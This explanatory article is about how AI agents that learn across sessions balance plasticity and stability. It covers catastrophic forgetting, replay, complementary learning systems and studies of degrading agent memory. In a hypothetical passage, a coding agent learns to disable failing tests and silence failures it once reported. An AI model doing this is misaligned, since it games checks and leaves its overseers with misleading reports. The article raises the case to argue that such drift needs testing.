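# Plasticity and stability in AI agents that learn across sessions

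## What it means for an agent to learn between sessions

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. Agents work in continuous runs called sessions. When a session ends, the system clears the model's working context, so the next session starts without it. An agent learns between sessions when something from an earlier session remains and changes what the agent does later. This may be a note, a saved tool, a rewritten instruction or a change to the model itself. Such an agent can improve with use, but it can also carry forward mistakes as easily as discoveries, and it can lose abilities it had before. Researchers who study brains and neural networks were working on a version of this problem, which they call the stability-plasticity dilemma, decades before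 anyone built agents on language models.

### Agents and sessions

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a model and a harness. The model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The harness is everything around the model: the standing instructions, the saved memory, the library of skills and the code that runs the loop. In the loop that *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the agent receives an observation, may look something up in memory, picks an action, and receives a new observation. The unedited log of the whole sequence is the session's raw record. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in such agents as updating the harness's saved state, the model's weights, or both.

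Most developers still build and test agents as if every session were the only one. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that this is convenient because, if nothing survives the session, checking the current instructions and permissions covers nearly everything. Those checks are not enough when an agent saves state, because a summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence, and a procedure that worked once can run again where it no longer fits.

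### Three places where learning can live

Suppose a coding agent works on a company's billing software. On Monday, a test of invoice totals fails. The agent searches the code for forty minutes, finds no bug, and works out that the test database holds old data. It reloads the data with a script, and the test passes. On Friday, in a new session, the same test fails.

During Monday's session the discovery sat in the working context, the text the model can read at that moment: instructions, opened files, command output and its own reasoning so far. Learning in context is immediate and needs no training, but it is short-lived and not fully dependable even while it lasts. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that performance can drop sharply as a context grows, and that summarising old material to save room permanently loses detail. By Friday the context is gone,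 and without another record of the discovery, the agent starts its search again.

An agent can carry lessons between sessions in a text memory, a store of writing outside the model. The harness copies some or all of it into the context of later sessions. If the agent saves the line "if the invoice test fails, reload the test data" on Monday, it can resolve the same failure in a minute on Friday. Commercial coding agents work this way. Claude Code loads instruction files that users write and notes that the model writes for itself, and Anthropic advises users to add an entry when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. People can read such a memory and correct or delete lines without changing the model.

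But an agent may not follow a saved note. Anthropic warns that the model treats these files as context, not as enforced settings, that it follows long files less reliably, and that it may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. A note can also be out of date. If a developer introduced a rounding error on Thursday, Friday's failure has a new cause. An agent that follows the saved note will reload data that was fine, and might take longer to find the bug than an agent with no memory.

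The last place to store what an agent learns is the model's weights. A developer could train the model on the raw record of Monday's session, so that Friday's agent reloads the data without needing a note. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the context and may carry over to similar tests in other projects. But Chen and colleagues call retraining after every session prohibitively expensive, and they cite evidence that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. A bad update, such as one based on a wrong diagnosis from Monday, is also hard to undo. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is much harder to trace where that experience came from, let it expire or delete it. Much recent research therefore leaves the weights alone and edits the harness.

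(Engineers can also save a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading. These are fast to reload, but they work only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly inspect or edit a single fact in them.)

### Plasticity and stability

Plasticity is how readily a system takes in new experience and acts on it, and stability is how well it keeps what it should keep. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named the tension between them the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness* (Grossberg, 1999) describes it as the problem of learning quickly and stably without catastrophically forgetting the past. A theory of the brain has to explain why people who learn a new friend's face do not suddenly forget their parents' faces.

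An earlier statement by Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, is more useful to someone building an agent. They require a system to be plastic towards significant new events and stable towards events that are irrelevant or often repeated, so the system needs a way to tell these apart. Their network has one part that refines familiar categories and another that detects unfamiliar input and triggers a search for a new category. They argue that without the second part, the first either becomes rigid and cannot form new categories or keeps recoding the old ones endlessly.

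More stability is not always better. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, points out that the settings that controlled an infant's arm would be useless for an adult's, so the brain ought to overwrite them. The agent ought likewise to overwrite the invoice note once the team replaces the reloading script. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that stability does not mean immutability. It also separates forgetting from an opposite failure called loss of plasticity, in which the changes left by earlier learning make a system less and less able to learn.

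### Catastrophic forgetting

People normally forget gradually, but a standard neural network can abruptly lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it. They trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the score was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of them correctly.

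This happens because all the facts share one set of weights. Training on the twos moves those weights to values that give the right answers for the twos, and nothing in the procedure preserves the old answers. One cannot simply remove the sharing, because it also lets a network generalise from examples it has seen to new ones. Much of the later work on the problem is about how to keep that ability without losing the old answers. It includes replay (mixing old examples into new training) and the theory that the brain pairs a fast memory with a slow one.

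Forgetting in a toy network that adds single digits is a poor guide to how badly a large modern model will forget. French reports two reasons for caution. Networks that seemed to have lost everything could sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, so part of the loss was shallow. And in highly regular domains, training the network beforehand on a broad random sample eliminated the interference. Language models start with an enormous amount of such prior training. They still forget, but how much they forget should be measured in each case.

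Nor does leaving the weights alone make an agent safe from forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model whose weights never changed, on streams of tasks that came in blocks of 50, each block of one kind. Their measures compare the learning agent with the same agent before it had learned anything. Write *B* for that starting accuracy on one kind of task, and *A* for its accuracy on separate test tasks of that kind at some later point. Then:

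- Plasticity is *A* at the end of the block that teaches this kind of task, minus *B*.
- Interference is the average amount by which *A* falls below *B* before that block begins.
- Forgetting is the amount by which *A* falls between the end of that block and the end of the stream.
- Stability is minus the sum of interference and forgetting, so zero is the best possible score.

In one stream of tasks, the first block held requests that left out necessary information, so the agent needed to ask for it. The agent's accuracy started at 53.8%. A method called GEPA, which rewrites a section of the agent's standing instructions based on its results, raised accuracy by 15.5 points. The next block held requests with nothing missing, where a needless question counted against the agent. By the end of that block, new text had displaced old text in the instructions, and the agent had lost 13 of the 15.5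 points on the first kind of task, leaving it only 2.5 points above its start. A similar problem occurs in stores that look up separate notes, where an old note may still exist but rank too low in the search for the agent to see it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines plasticity as an agent's gain on unseen games divided by the dollar cost of the learning. The two approaches can rank agents differently. On a combination of chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, but Claude Fable 5 reached the higher final level.

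### Two meanings of stability

All of these scores are based on tasks done correctly, so they measure only whether an agent keeps its knowledge and skills. But people who worry about long-running agents often use "stability" to mean that an agent keeps its goals and behaviour, including what it refuses to do and what it reports to its users. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) similarly distinguishes consistency of state from consistency of goals, though it focuses mainly on agents that lose sight of an assigned objective. Drift is unintended change in an agent's goals or behaviour as it accumulates experience.

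The billing agent can have either kind of stability, in its skills or in its conduct, without the other. For example, a user under deadline might tell it one evening to switch off a failing test so that a release can go out, and it might save the lesson "when a test blocks a release, disable it". Six months later, it could still repair every fault it could repair in the spring, so an exam made of old repair tasks would show no change, but it would now silence failures that it used to report. In another case, a clean-up might delete a second agent's note about reloading the data. That agent would have forgotten a skill and would waste forty minutes on Friday, but it would still report that the test fails, as it always has, and leave the test switched on.

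The first agent is the more dangerous of the two, but a test of ability alone would rate it higher, so evaluators need to test for drift separately.

### The central question

One cautious approach is to slow learning down. The system turns raw records into lessons, meaning general statements or procedures, but holds each lesson back until it passes a test, called a gate. Existing products already do a little of this. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, the software waits until a conversation has been idle for a while before writing memories from it, and users can exclude conversations that drew on web searches or outside tools. Neither measure checks whether a lesson is true. The agents that Singh and colleagues studied had to pass structural and executable checks before they could save anything. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go, but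 even with these checks, an error in a tool it had built for itself sharply lowered its score at the last checkpoint.

The obvious worry is that caution makes an agent less capable. Put precisely: given the same model, the same starting harness and the same stream of tasks, does an agent that delays and tests what it may learn perform worse than

- an agent that acts on every lesson at once,
- an agent that keeps only raw records and consults them when needed, or
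- an agent that does not learn at all?

The last comparison matters because an agent's performance can fall as it takes notes. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in the game NetHack fell from about 570 to about 420 over forty rounds of note-taking, though with ten games a round, some of the drop may be chance. The comparison with raw records shows whether distilling lessons is worth the effort, since a log contains no false generalisations but fills the context with irrelevant detail. "Perform" can also be measured in more than one way. Chen and colleagues report both an agent's average advantage over the whole stream and its advantage at the end. A delay in learning mostly lowers the average, because the agent works without a lesson it could have had.

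Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose each lesson bears on the next 50 sessions. A true lesson saves 20 minutes in every session where it is active, and a false one wastes 60. The gate holds each lesson back for five sessions, wrongly rejects one true lesson in ten, and catches eight false ones in ten. An agent that learns nothing scores zero, and the average minutes saved per lesson are:

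| Share of lessons that are false | Learning at once | Delayed and tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 920 | 783 |
| 20% | 200 | 540 |
| 30% | −200 | 405 |

When nearly all lessons are true, the gate reduces the benefit of learning by about 15%. When a fifth are false, it more than doubles the benefit, and when three in ten are false, learning at once is worse than never learning. However, these figures are too favorable to the gate, because they ignore the resources its tests use and assume that users never delete a false lesson. If users notice and delete a false lesson after it has been active for three sessions, learning at once has the larger benefit when a fifth of lessons are false, at 764 minutes compared with 641 for the gate. The gate's value therefore depends a good deal on how often an agent's lessons are false and how long a false one survives.

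## Why two learning speeds and replay reduce forgetting

An agent that waits five sessions to use a true lesson goes without its benefit in those sessions. But learning slowly also lets a neural network take in something new without losing what it already knows. The best-known explanation, complementary learning systems theory, comes from research on the brain. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argue that a fast store of particular episodes trains a slow store of general knowledge. Researchers still dispute some of the theory's claims about brains, but a reader can check its claims about networks with a little arithmetic.

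### A fast store that teaches a slow one

The theory starts from evidence about amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgery had removed large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. HM could not remember events from after the operation or from the weeks and months before it, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Patients with similar damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

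Experiments on rats show the pattern more clearly. In two of them, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats that lost it after a longer delay did much better. Something must build up outside the hippocampus while the hippocampus is still working. If the brain simply kept two copies of each memory, one that fades quickly and one that fades slowly, an older memory should never survive the damage better than a newer one.

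McClelland and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. The connections there change slightly, but too little for the person to recall the event from them.
2. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern and stores it at once, through large changes to its own connections. Only a few of its neurons fire for any one event, so similar events get distinct codes.
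3. Later, a fragment of the event, such as the place where it happened, revives the hippocampal pattern. The pattern completes itself and recreates the original activity in the cortex. This also happens during rest and sleep, and it is what researchers mean by replay.
4. At each replay the cortical connections change slightly again. After many replays, mixed with other experiences, the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

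Good evidence supports the third step, at least in rodents. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) reviews recordings from resting and sleeping rats. Hippocampal cells that fired in sequence as the rat moved along a route fire in sequence again during rest and sleep, about 20 times faster. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry these sequences impairs consolidation.

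McClelland and colleagues used an artificial network to show how the cortex could forget earlier knowledge if it learned each event directly.

### Teaching a network about penguins

David Rumelhart designed the network to answer questions about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it should switch on every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". McClelland and colleagues trained it with 500 passes through a set of facts about trees, flowers, birds and fish, adjusting the weights slightly after each fact. After 200 passes, its internal codes separated plants from animals. After 500, they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish, although nobody had built those groupings in.

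These codes let the network generalise. The researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only that it is a bird, mixing this fact with the old ones. The network then gave suitable answers about what a sparrow has and can do, because its code for the sparrow was close to its codes for the robin and the canary.

Next they taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. In one version, which they call focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In the other, interleaved learning, they added these facts to the full set and continued training on everything. The weight adjustments were the same size in both.

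The network learned the penguin facts much faster with focused learning, but it also came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since a fish can do everything a penguin can, but its answers about other birds became much worse. Interleaved learning was slower, partly because the penguin came up less often and each presentation taught the network less. The network still learned the penguin facts eventually, and interference was never more than slight.

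Shared weights explain both the success with the sparrow and the damage from the penguin. Researchers have reduced the damage by giving each item a more separate code, but McClelland and colleagues point out that a network with such codes also generalises less. They suggest that the brain avoids this trade-off by storing separate codes in the hippocampus and overlapping ones in the cortex.

They also report a then-unpublished observation by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that suggests focused learning harms real brains too. Highly repetitive movements made the relevant parts of sensory cortex respond less distinctly, and the affected limb lost coordination. Therapy that interleaved different exercises corrected the problem.

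### Why the slow store has to be slow

McClelland and colleagues give two reasons for small adjustments. One is that a single experience is only a sample of how the world behaves. Take a weight *w* that should settle at the average of some quantity, and let *x* be the latest observation. A simple learning rule is:

change in *w* = *ε* × (*x* − *w*)

The learning rate *ε* lies between 0 and 1. At *ε* = 1, *w* is just the last observation. At *ε* = 0.1, *w* eventually becomes about as steady as an average of 19 observations, but it responds slowly when the world really changes. After ten observations from the new situation, *w* still has 35% of the distance left to cover.

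Small steps also help because the best change to one weight depends on the values of all the others. Changing many weights by a large amount at once can undo the benefit, because each change alters the effect of the rest. With small steps, the learning procedure can measure the errors again before changing the weights further.

No single learning rate gives both stable knowledge and an immediate response to one event. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on, without waiting for more encounters to shift an average. A fast store of episodes makes this possible while the slow store keeps averaging over many experiences.

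### Forgetting and replay with two weights

A network with two weights can show both the damage from focused learning and the effect of replay. The network multiplies each of its two input numbers by the matching weight and adds the results. It should output 1 for the input A = (1, 1) and 0 for the input B = (1, 0). Both weights start at 0.5, so it correctly outputs 1 for A but outputs 0.5 for B.

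Suppose we now train it on B alone, always making the smallest change that corrects the answer. Only the first weight moves, from 0.5 to 0, because B has a zero in second place. The answer to B is now right, but the answer to A has fallen to 0.5. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* states more generally that weights which solve a new task are not guaranteed to solve an old one.

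If training goes back to A, then to B again, and so on, the weights change as follows:

| Step | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fit B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fit A | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fit B | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fit A | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Fit B | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Going back to A between fits to B is the simplest form of replay. The error on A after each fit to B halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. The weights approach (0, 1), which answers both inputs correctly. This solution existed from the start, but training on B alone stopped at the nearest weights that solved B.

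The swings are large because each step corrects the answer completely. If training alternates between A and B in very small steps instead, A is never off by more than about 0.14 on the way to the same solution. The penguin network behaved similarly, with slight interference during interleaved learning and a correct result at the end.

So the conflict between A and B only makes training take longer. How much longer depends on how similar the inputs are. If A were (0, 1), it would share nothing with B, so fitting one would never disturb the other, but learning one wouldn't help with the other either. If B were (1, 0.9), almost the same as A, the weights (−9, 10) would still solve both, but with exact fits the error would take about 250 rounds to halve. When an agent improves at one task and gets worse at another, more training on both may therefore solve the problem, or it may take impractically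 long to do so.

### When no weights fit

More replay and longer training cannot resolve some conflicts. Suppose the right answer to A is 1 on Monday and 0 on Friday. Monday's answer requires the two weights to add up to 1, and Friday's requires them to add up to 0, so no pair of weights can produce both. Fitting each answer exactly would make the output alternate between 1 and 0, and small steps would leave it near 0.5, which is wrong on both days.

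An extra input can help if it distinguishes the two situations. Suppose a third number is 0 on Monday and 1 on Friday. The weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) then give 1 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1). For the agent that maintains billing software, "reload the test data" and "look for a bug" are contradictory responses to the same failing invoice test, unless the agent also checks how old the data is and whether anyone has changed the invoicing code. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on asking for missing information, the requests contained the cue that distinguished the situations.

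Without such a cue, someone has to choose. If the team has replaced its reloading script, the old and new commands cannot both be right, and a mix of the two would not run.

A cue that distinguishes two tasks makes it possible for one network to handle both, but the network still has to be trained in a way that produces that result. Besides the network that forgot its addition facts, McClelland and colleagues describe one that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel. The network then learned a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana, and extra inputs showed which list was in force. People who learn two such lists can still recall more than half of the first after mastering the second, but the network lost practically the whole first list before it got anything on the second one right. An agent's records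 therefore need to preserve the details that distinguish similar cases, and the training or review has to present those cases together.

### New knowledge that fits can be quick to learn

According to the 1995 theory, consolidation is slow in general, but later experiments showed that it can be fast. In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) trained rats in an arena where each of six flavours of food was buried at its own spot. A rat tasted a flavour in a start box and then had to find where that flavour was buried. The rats took a month to learn all six pairs of flavour and place, according to Science News' *Rats take fast route to remembering*.

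The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new ones and gave the rats a single trial on each. The rats remembered the new pairs a day later. Two days after the training, far sooner than most scientists thought consolidation could finish, the researchers destroyed about 90% of the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered both new pairs, so the memories no longer depended on the hippocampus. They could not learn further pairs, which suggests that learning new pairs still required the hippocampus.

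A schema, a framework of knowledge into which the new pairs fitted, seems to have helped the rats learn quickly. General practice at the task does not explain their speed. When the researchers moved the rats to a different room, with new flavours and a new layout, even those with an intact hippocampus learned as slowly as they had the first time.

The network simulations suggest why this could happen. The sparrow required little new learning from the network because most of what is true of it was already true of other birds. In the two-weight network, once the weights are (0, 1), a new input (0, 2) with target 2 requires no weight change. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to allow rapid cortical learning when new information is consistent with what the cortex already holds. *Schema-dependent gene activation and memory encoding in neocortex* (Tse, Takeuchi and colleagues,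 2011) reports a striking rise in the activity of certain genes in part of the rats' prefrontal cortex while the rats were learning new pairs, which challenges a clean division between a fast hippocampus and a slow cortex.

Lessons that fit what an agent already knows disturb little of that knowledge, so a gate can let them through quickly without causing much interference. But these lessons can still be false. If the agent already believes that stale data causes every invoice failure, another false diagnosis of stale data will fit perfectly.

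### Choosing what to replay

AI researchers used replay well before language-model agents existed. Kumaran told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory inspired parts of the networks that reached human-level scores in games such as Space Invaders and Breakout. Those networks stored recent play in a buffer and replayed episodes from it in mixed order, so that no single run of similar experience dominated their learning. Language-model developers use the same idea when they mix old training examples with new ones.

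Replay can repeat some experiences disproportionately often. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that rats replay routes through rewarded places more often. They propose that the hippocampus gives extra weight to surprising, rewarding or informative events, so that what the cortex learns does not depend only on how often events happen. If an animal meets a lion on one in a hundred visits to a watering hole, and replays that visit ten times as often as each ordinary visit, the lion visit makes up about 9% of what the cortex learns from.

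Whether this helps depends on what the cortex is learning. An animal that needs to recognise lions quickly benefits from more examples of them, but 9% is nine times too high as an estimate of how often lions appear. An agent that mostly reviews its worst failures could likewise become good at spotting them but expect them too often. Kumaran and colleagues leave open which older memories the brain interleaves with a new one. It might replay everything recent, only related memories, or patterns that the cortex generates from its existing knowledge.

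### When copying memories does harm

This account assumes that what the fast store holds is worth copying. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that it often isn't, because experiences contain coincidences as well as regularities. In their example, a girl spending a day at a lake with her father benefits from learning that the birds there fly and swim, and that strawberries taste sweet. But her father's shirt matched the strawberries by coincidence, and expecting that to happen again would mislead her.

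The researchers tested the argument with three connected networks. A "teacher" stands for the environment. It uses fixed weights to turn 100 input numbers into one output, then adds random noise. A "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores 100 of the teacher's examples after one exposure to each. A "student" stands for the cortex and learns from the notebook's replays. The researchers measured the student's error on the stored examples and on new examples from the same teacher.

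When the teacher had no noise, more replay always helped. With moderate noise, the student's error on new examples fell at first and then rose, even as its error on the stored examples kept shrinking. The student had begun to overfit, meaning that it was learning the noise. Replay encourages overfitting by presenting the same noisy examples repeatedly. When noise dominated, any consolidation could make the student worse on new examples.

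The two-weight network can do the same thing. Suppose the true rule is the weights (0.5, 0.5) and the notebook holds two records. The first, input (1, 1) with target 1, is correct. The second, input (1, 0.9) with target 1.05, is slightly wrong, because the true answer is 0.95. Fitting the correct record from zero weights moves them to (0.5, 0.5), exactly the true rule, though real data would rarely give an exact match. But the second record still shows an error of 0.1, so replay continues to push the weights towards (1.5, −0.5), the only values that match both records. With those weights, the network answers −0.5 to the new input (0, 1) instead of 0.5, so an error of 0.1 in one record has become an error of 1 on a new case. The weights take about 250 rounds of replay to get halfway to those values, which leaves plenty of time to stop.

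Sun and colleagues propose that consolidation should stop when more of it would harm generalisation. One way to find that point is to keep some of the stored examples, say a tenth, out of replay, test the student on them, and stop replay when the error starts to rise. The student never memorises its experiences perfectly, but the notebook still holds them, so the whole system can recall the past and predict new cases.

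This gives a reason to expect gating to improve capability, whereas interleaving shows only that a slow learner can eventually catch up. In these simulations, a learner that stopped at the right time did better on new cases than one that absorbed everything from the same experience. The advantage was greatest when the number of stored examples was about equal to the number of weights, because fitting every example then distorts the weights most.

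The gate doesn't help, though, if experience is perfectly reliable, and the student could have learned from the examples held out for testing. The gate also has to test the right property. Sun and colleagues argue for predictability over frequency, so a brain should consolidate frequent misinformation less than a rare insight from a wise source. This matters for an agent because it can produce its own repetitions. If a false note makes the billing agent blame stale data every week, its records will soon contain many diagnoses of stale data, all from the same mistake.

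As an account of the brain, the proposal would explain why some memories seem to depend permanently on the hippocampus, which the original theory does not. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that matching it to past experiments means guessing how predictable each task was. Most of their simulations also use simple linear networks that learn from correct answers plus noise. They leave reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, to future work. They also note that some machine-learning methods fit their training data exactly and still generalise well. The simulations show that a gate can improve capability, but not how large the improvement would be for a language-model agent.

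### Where the comparison with text memory fails

Many agents now keep a log of raw records and a separate store of lessons, and their designers often cite complementary learning systems theory. The theory's division between two stores fits these agents well enough, but its reasons for expecting replay to improve the slow store mostly do not apply, because they depend on small weight changes and these agents rewrite notes instead.

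Suppose the billing agent's note reads "if the invoice test fails and the test data is more than a week old, reload the data". A training step can change a weight by a hundredth of its value, but a rewrite of this note either keeps the condition about the data's age or drops it. If the condition is dropped, the next rewrite starts from the shorter note, and the agent can recover the condition only from the raw record. Training also measures the error on every replayed case and corrects the weights in proportion, so opposite mistakes tend to cancel out. A language model that tidies up a file of notes usually has no such measurement.

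Mixing different kinds of material protects old knowledge in a network, but it can make text memory worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that a language model distils worse lessons from a batch of mixed tasks than from batches that each hold one kind of task. The model merges procedures that do not belong together. The resulting notes contain confidently worded rules that were never true, whereas a network that forgets only loses its old answers. Putting more old cases into the prompt of a model that rewrites notes is therefore not equivalent to replay. Testing the rewritten note on old cases, and rejecting it if the agent now fails them, would be closer.

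Raw records are also more useful to a language model than they were in the simulations by Sun and colleagues, where the notebook on its own predicted new cases poorly because a new input almost never lies close to a stored one. A language model can often use its broad general knowledge to work out how a logged case bears on a new one, even without a distilled lesson. An agent that keeps only raw records is therefore a much stronger competitor than the theory would suggest.

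One way to bring back small changes is to store numbers alongside the text. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, describe a design called Memini, in which the memory is a network of links between concepts and the language model's weights never change. Each link has a fast strength *f* and a slow strength *s*, which change over time as follows:

rate of change of *f* = −*f*/*τ*₁ + *C*(*s* − *f*) + *I*

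rate of change of *s* = −*s*/*τ*₂ + *C*(*f* − *s*)

The input *I* is positive when a document mentions both concepts and zero otherwise. The constants *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ set how long each strength lasts, with *τ*₂ much larger, and *C* sets how strongly the two strengths pull on each other. A single mention raises *f*, which soon fades. Repeated mentions gradually raise *s*, which then holds *f* up between mentions. Searches use only *f*, so a new association is available at once and a well-supported one stays available.

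Pattichis and Dovrolis present this as an early design, with only an initial check on a stream of Wikipedia documents. It restores gradual change, but it consolidates what appears often, and Sun and colleagues warn against using frequency as the signal. A false claim that many documents repeat would grow stronger, and a document that mentions only one of two linked concepts does not count against the link. The links also have no labels, so Memini could connect "invoice test" with "reload data" but could not record that the advice holds only when the data is old.

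## Turning session records into lessons without losing the evidence

When a session ends, an agent with a text memory can keep the raw record, delete it, or distil it into a lesson. The billing agent's log from Monday might run to hundreds of lines, with only one fact that matters on Friday. The lesson fits on one line: "If the invoice test fails and the test data is more than a week old, reload the data." But the log also records what the agent ruled out before it suspected the data, and how it found out the data was old. If the agent deletes the log after writing the lesson, nobody can check where the one-week condition came from.

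A system can distil session records into lessons and still keep the records. Many memory systems instead write a summary, delete the original records, and start the next update from the summary. Much of the evidence against lessons comes from these systems.

### Five ways to treat the same experience

The most thorough test so far is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, the study in which Zhang and colleagues found that mixed batches produce worse lessons. Its main environment, ARC-AGI Stream, uses visual puzzles that show pairs of coloured grids before and after a change. The model has to write a Python function that makes the change. The researchers generated the puzzles from six rules for selecting objects in a grid, such as "the largest object" or "everything inside the frame", and seven operations on those objects, such as recolouring them, so they knew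 which puzzles belonged together. The model updates its memory as the puzzles arrive in a stream. In the main runs, the puzzles come with correct solutions.

The study compares these treatments:

- **Static**: the model sees the whole pool of records at once and writes its lessons in one pass.
- **Stream**: the model sees the records a few at a time and revises its lessons after each batch.
- **Force**: the model must distil every batch in the stream, and no raw record survives to the next round.
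- **Auto**: the model chooses at each step whether to retain, delete or consolidate, and has separate stores for records and lessons.
- **Episodic only**: the model may keep or delete records but cannot write lessons.

### More experience, worse lessons

WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. The agent's success score was 0.64 with lessons from 8 example sessions but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

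The researchers took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already solved without a memory, gave it the correct solutions, had it distil them into lessons, and set it the puzzles again. It solved 18 with lessons written in a single pass, but only 10 with lessons revised batch by batch. The prompts and solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating must account for the difference.

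That single run overstates the effect. The researchers picked puzzles that the model had solved every time, and some of those successes were probably lucky. Over ten repeats, one-pass lessons averaged 70.0% and streamed lessons 55.8%, a gap about a third as wide as in the single run. A larger check used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. It succeeded on 58.5% of attempts with no memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten passes. This selection may have inflated the no-memory score, but it cannot explain the drop of nearly 17 points between the first pass and the tenth.

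One run shows how a memory can make a model fail a puzzle it could otherwise solve. GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times, updating its lessons after each puzzle, and ended with a single lesson for all six puzzle families: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle then required only removing every object of one colour. The model wrote eight lines of code that passed all ten tests without the memory, but with it, the model looked for a frame, produced an empty grid, and failed all ten.

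Zhang and colleagues also tried handing over control. They ran four models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let each model inspect, revise and delete its own memory as it liked. The scores are puzzles solved out of 50:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
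| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four agents' scores rose and then fell. The middle column partly reflects luck, because it shows the best of several checkpoints and chance can easily move a score out of 50 by three or four. GPT-5.5's rise of one puzzle is too small to be evidence of improvement, and its fall of six is only suggestive. The falls of 11 are harder to dismiss, and DeepSeek's agent finished with a lower score than it would have had without notes.

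Prompt length does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles to about 790,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy was less than four points lower than with 99,000. Better instructions only partly helped. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that Chen and colleagues also tested, raised the score with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. Its prompt told the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with its own reasoning.

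### Which step does the damage

An update to a store of lessons can go wrong at several points. The model may lose something when it first distils a record, its older lessons may bias how it reads new ones, and it may damage good lessons while editing them. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what the update could see and do. GPT-5.4 updated its lessons after every puzzle, 400 times:

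| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%.

The first and third rows differ only in whether the model could rewrite lessons in place, and forbidding this improved performance by about 21 points. Deletion helped, since the agent that could add and delete lessons did 14 points better than the one that could only add them. So the problem with the default is editing, where the model overwrites the old version of a lesson with a new one.

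Hiding the existing lessons from the model during updates added another 20 points over only adding lessons. But when the model updated after every eight puzzles, hiding the old lessons made results slightly worse at the checkpoints the researchers could measure, while forbidding rewrites still helped by about 18 points. Hiding lessons is also impractical because a model that can't see its stored lessons can't avoid duplicating them. In batches of eight, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries, which eventually exceeded the context window.

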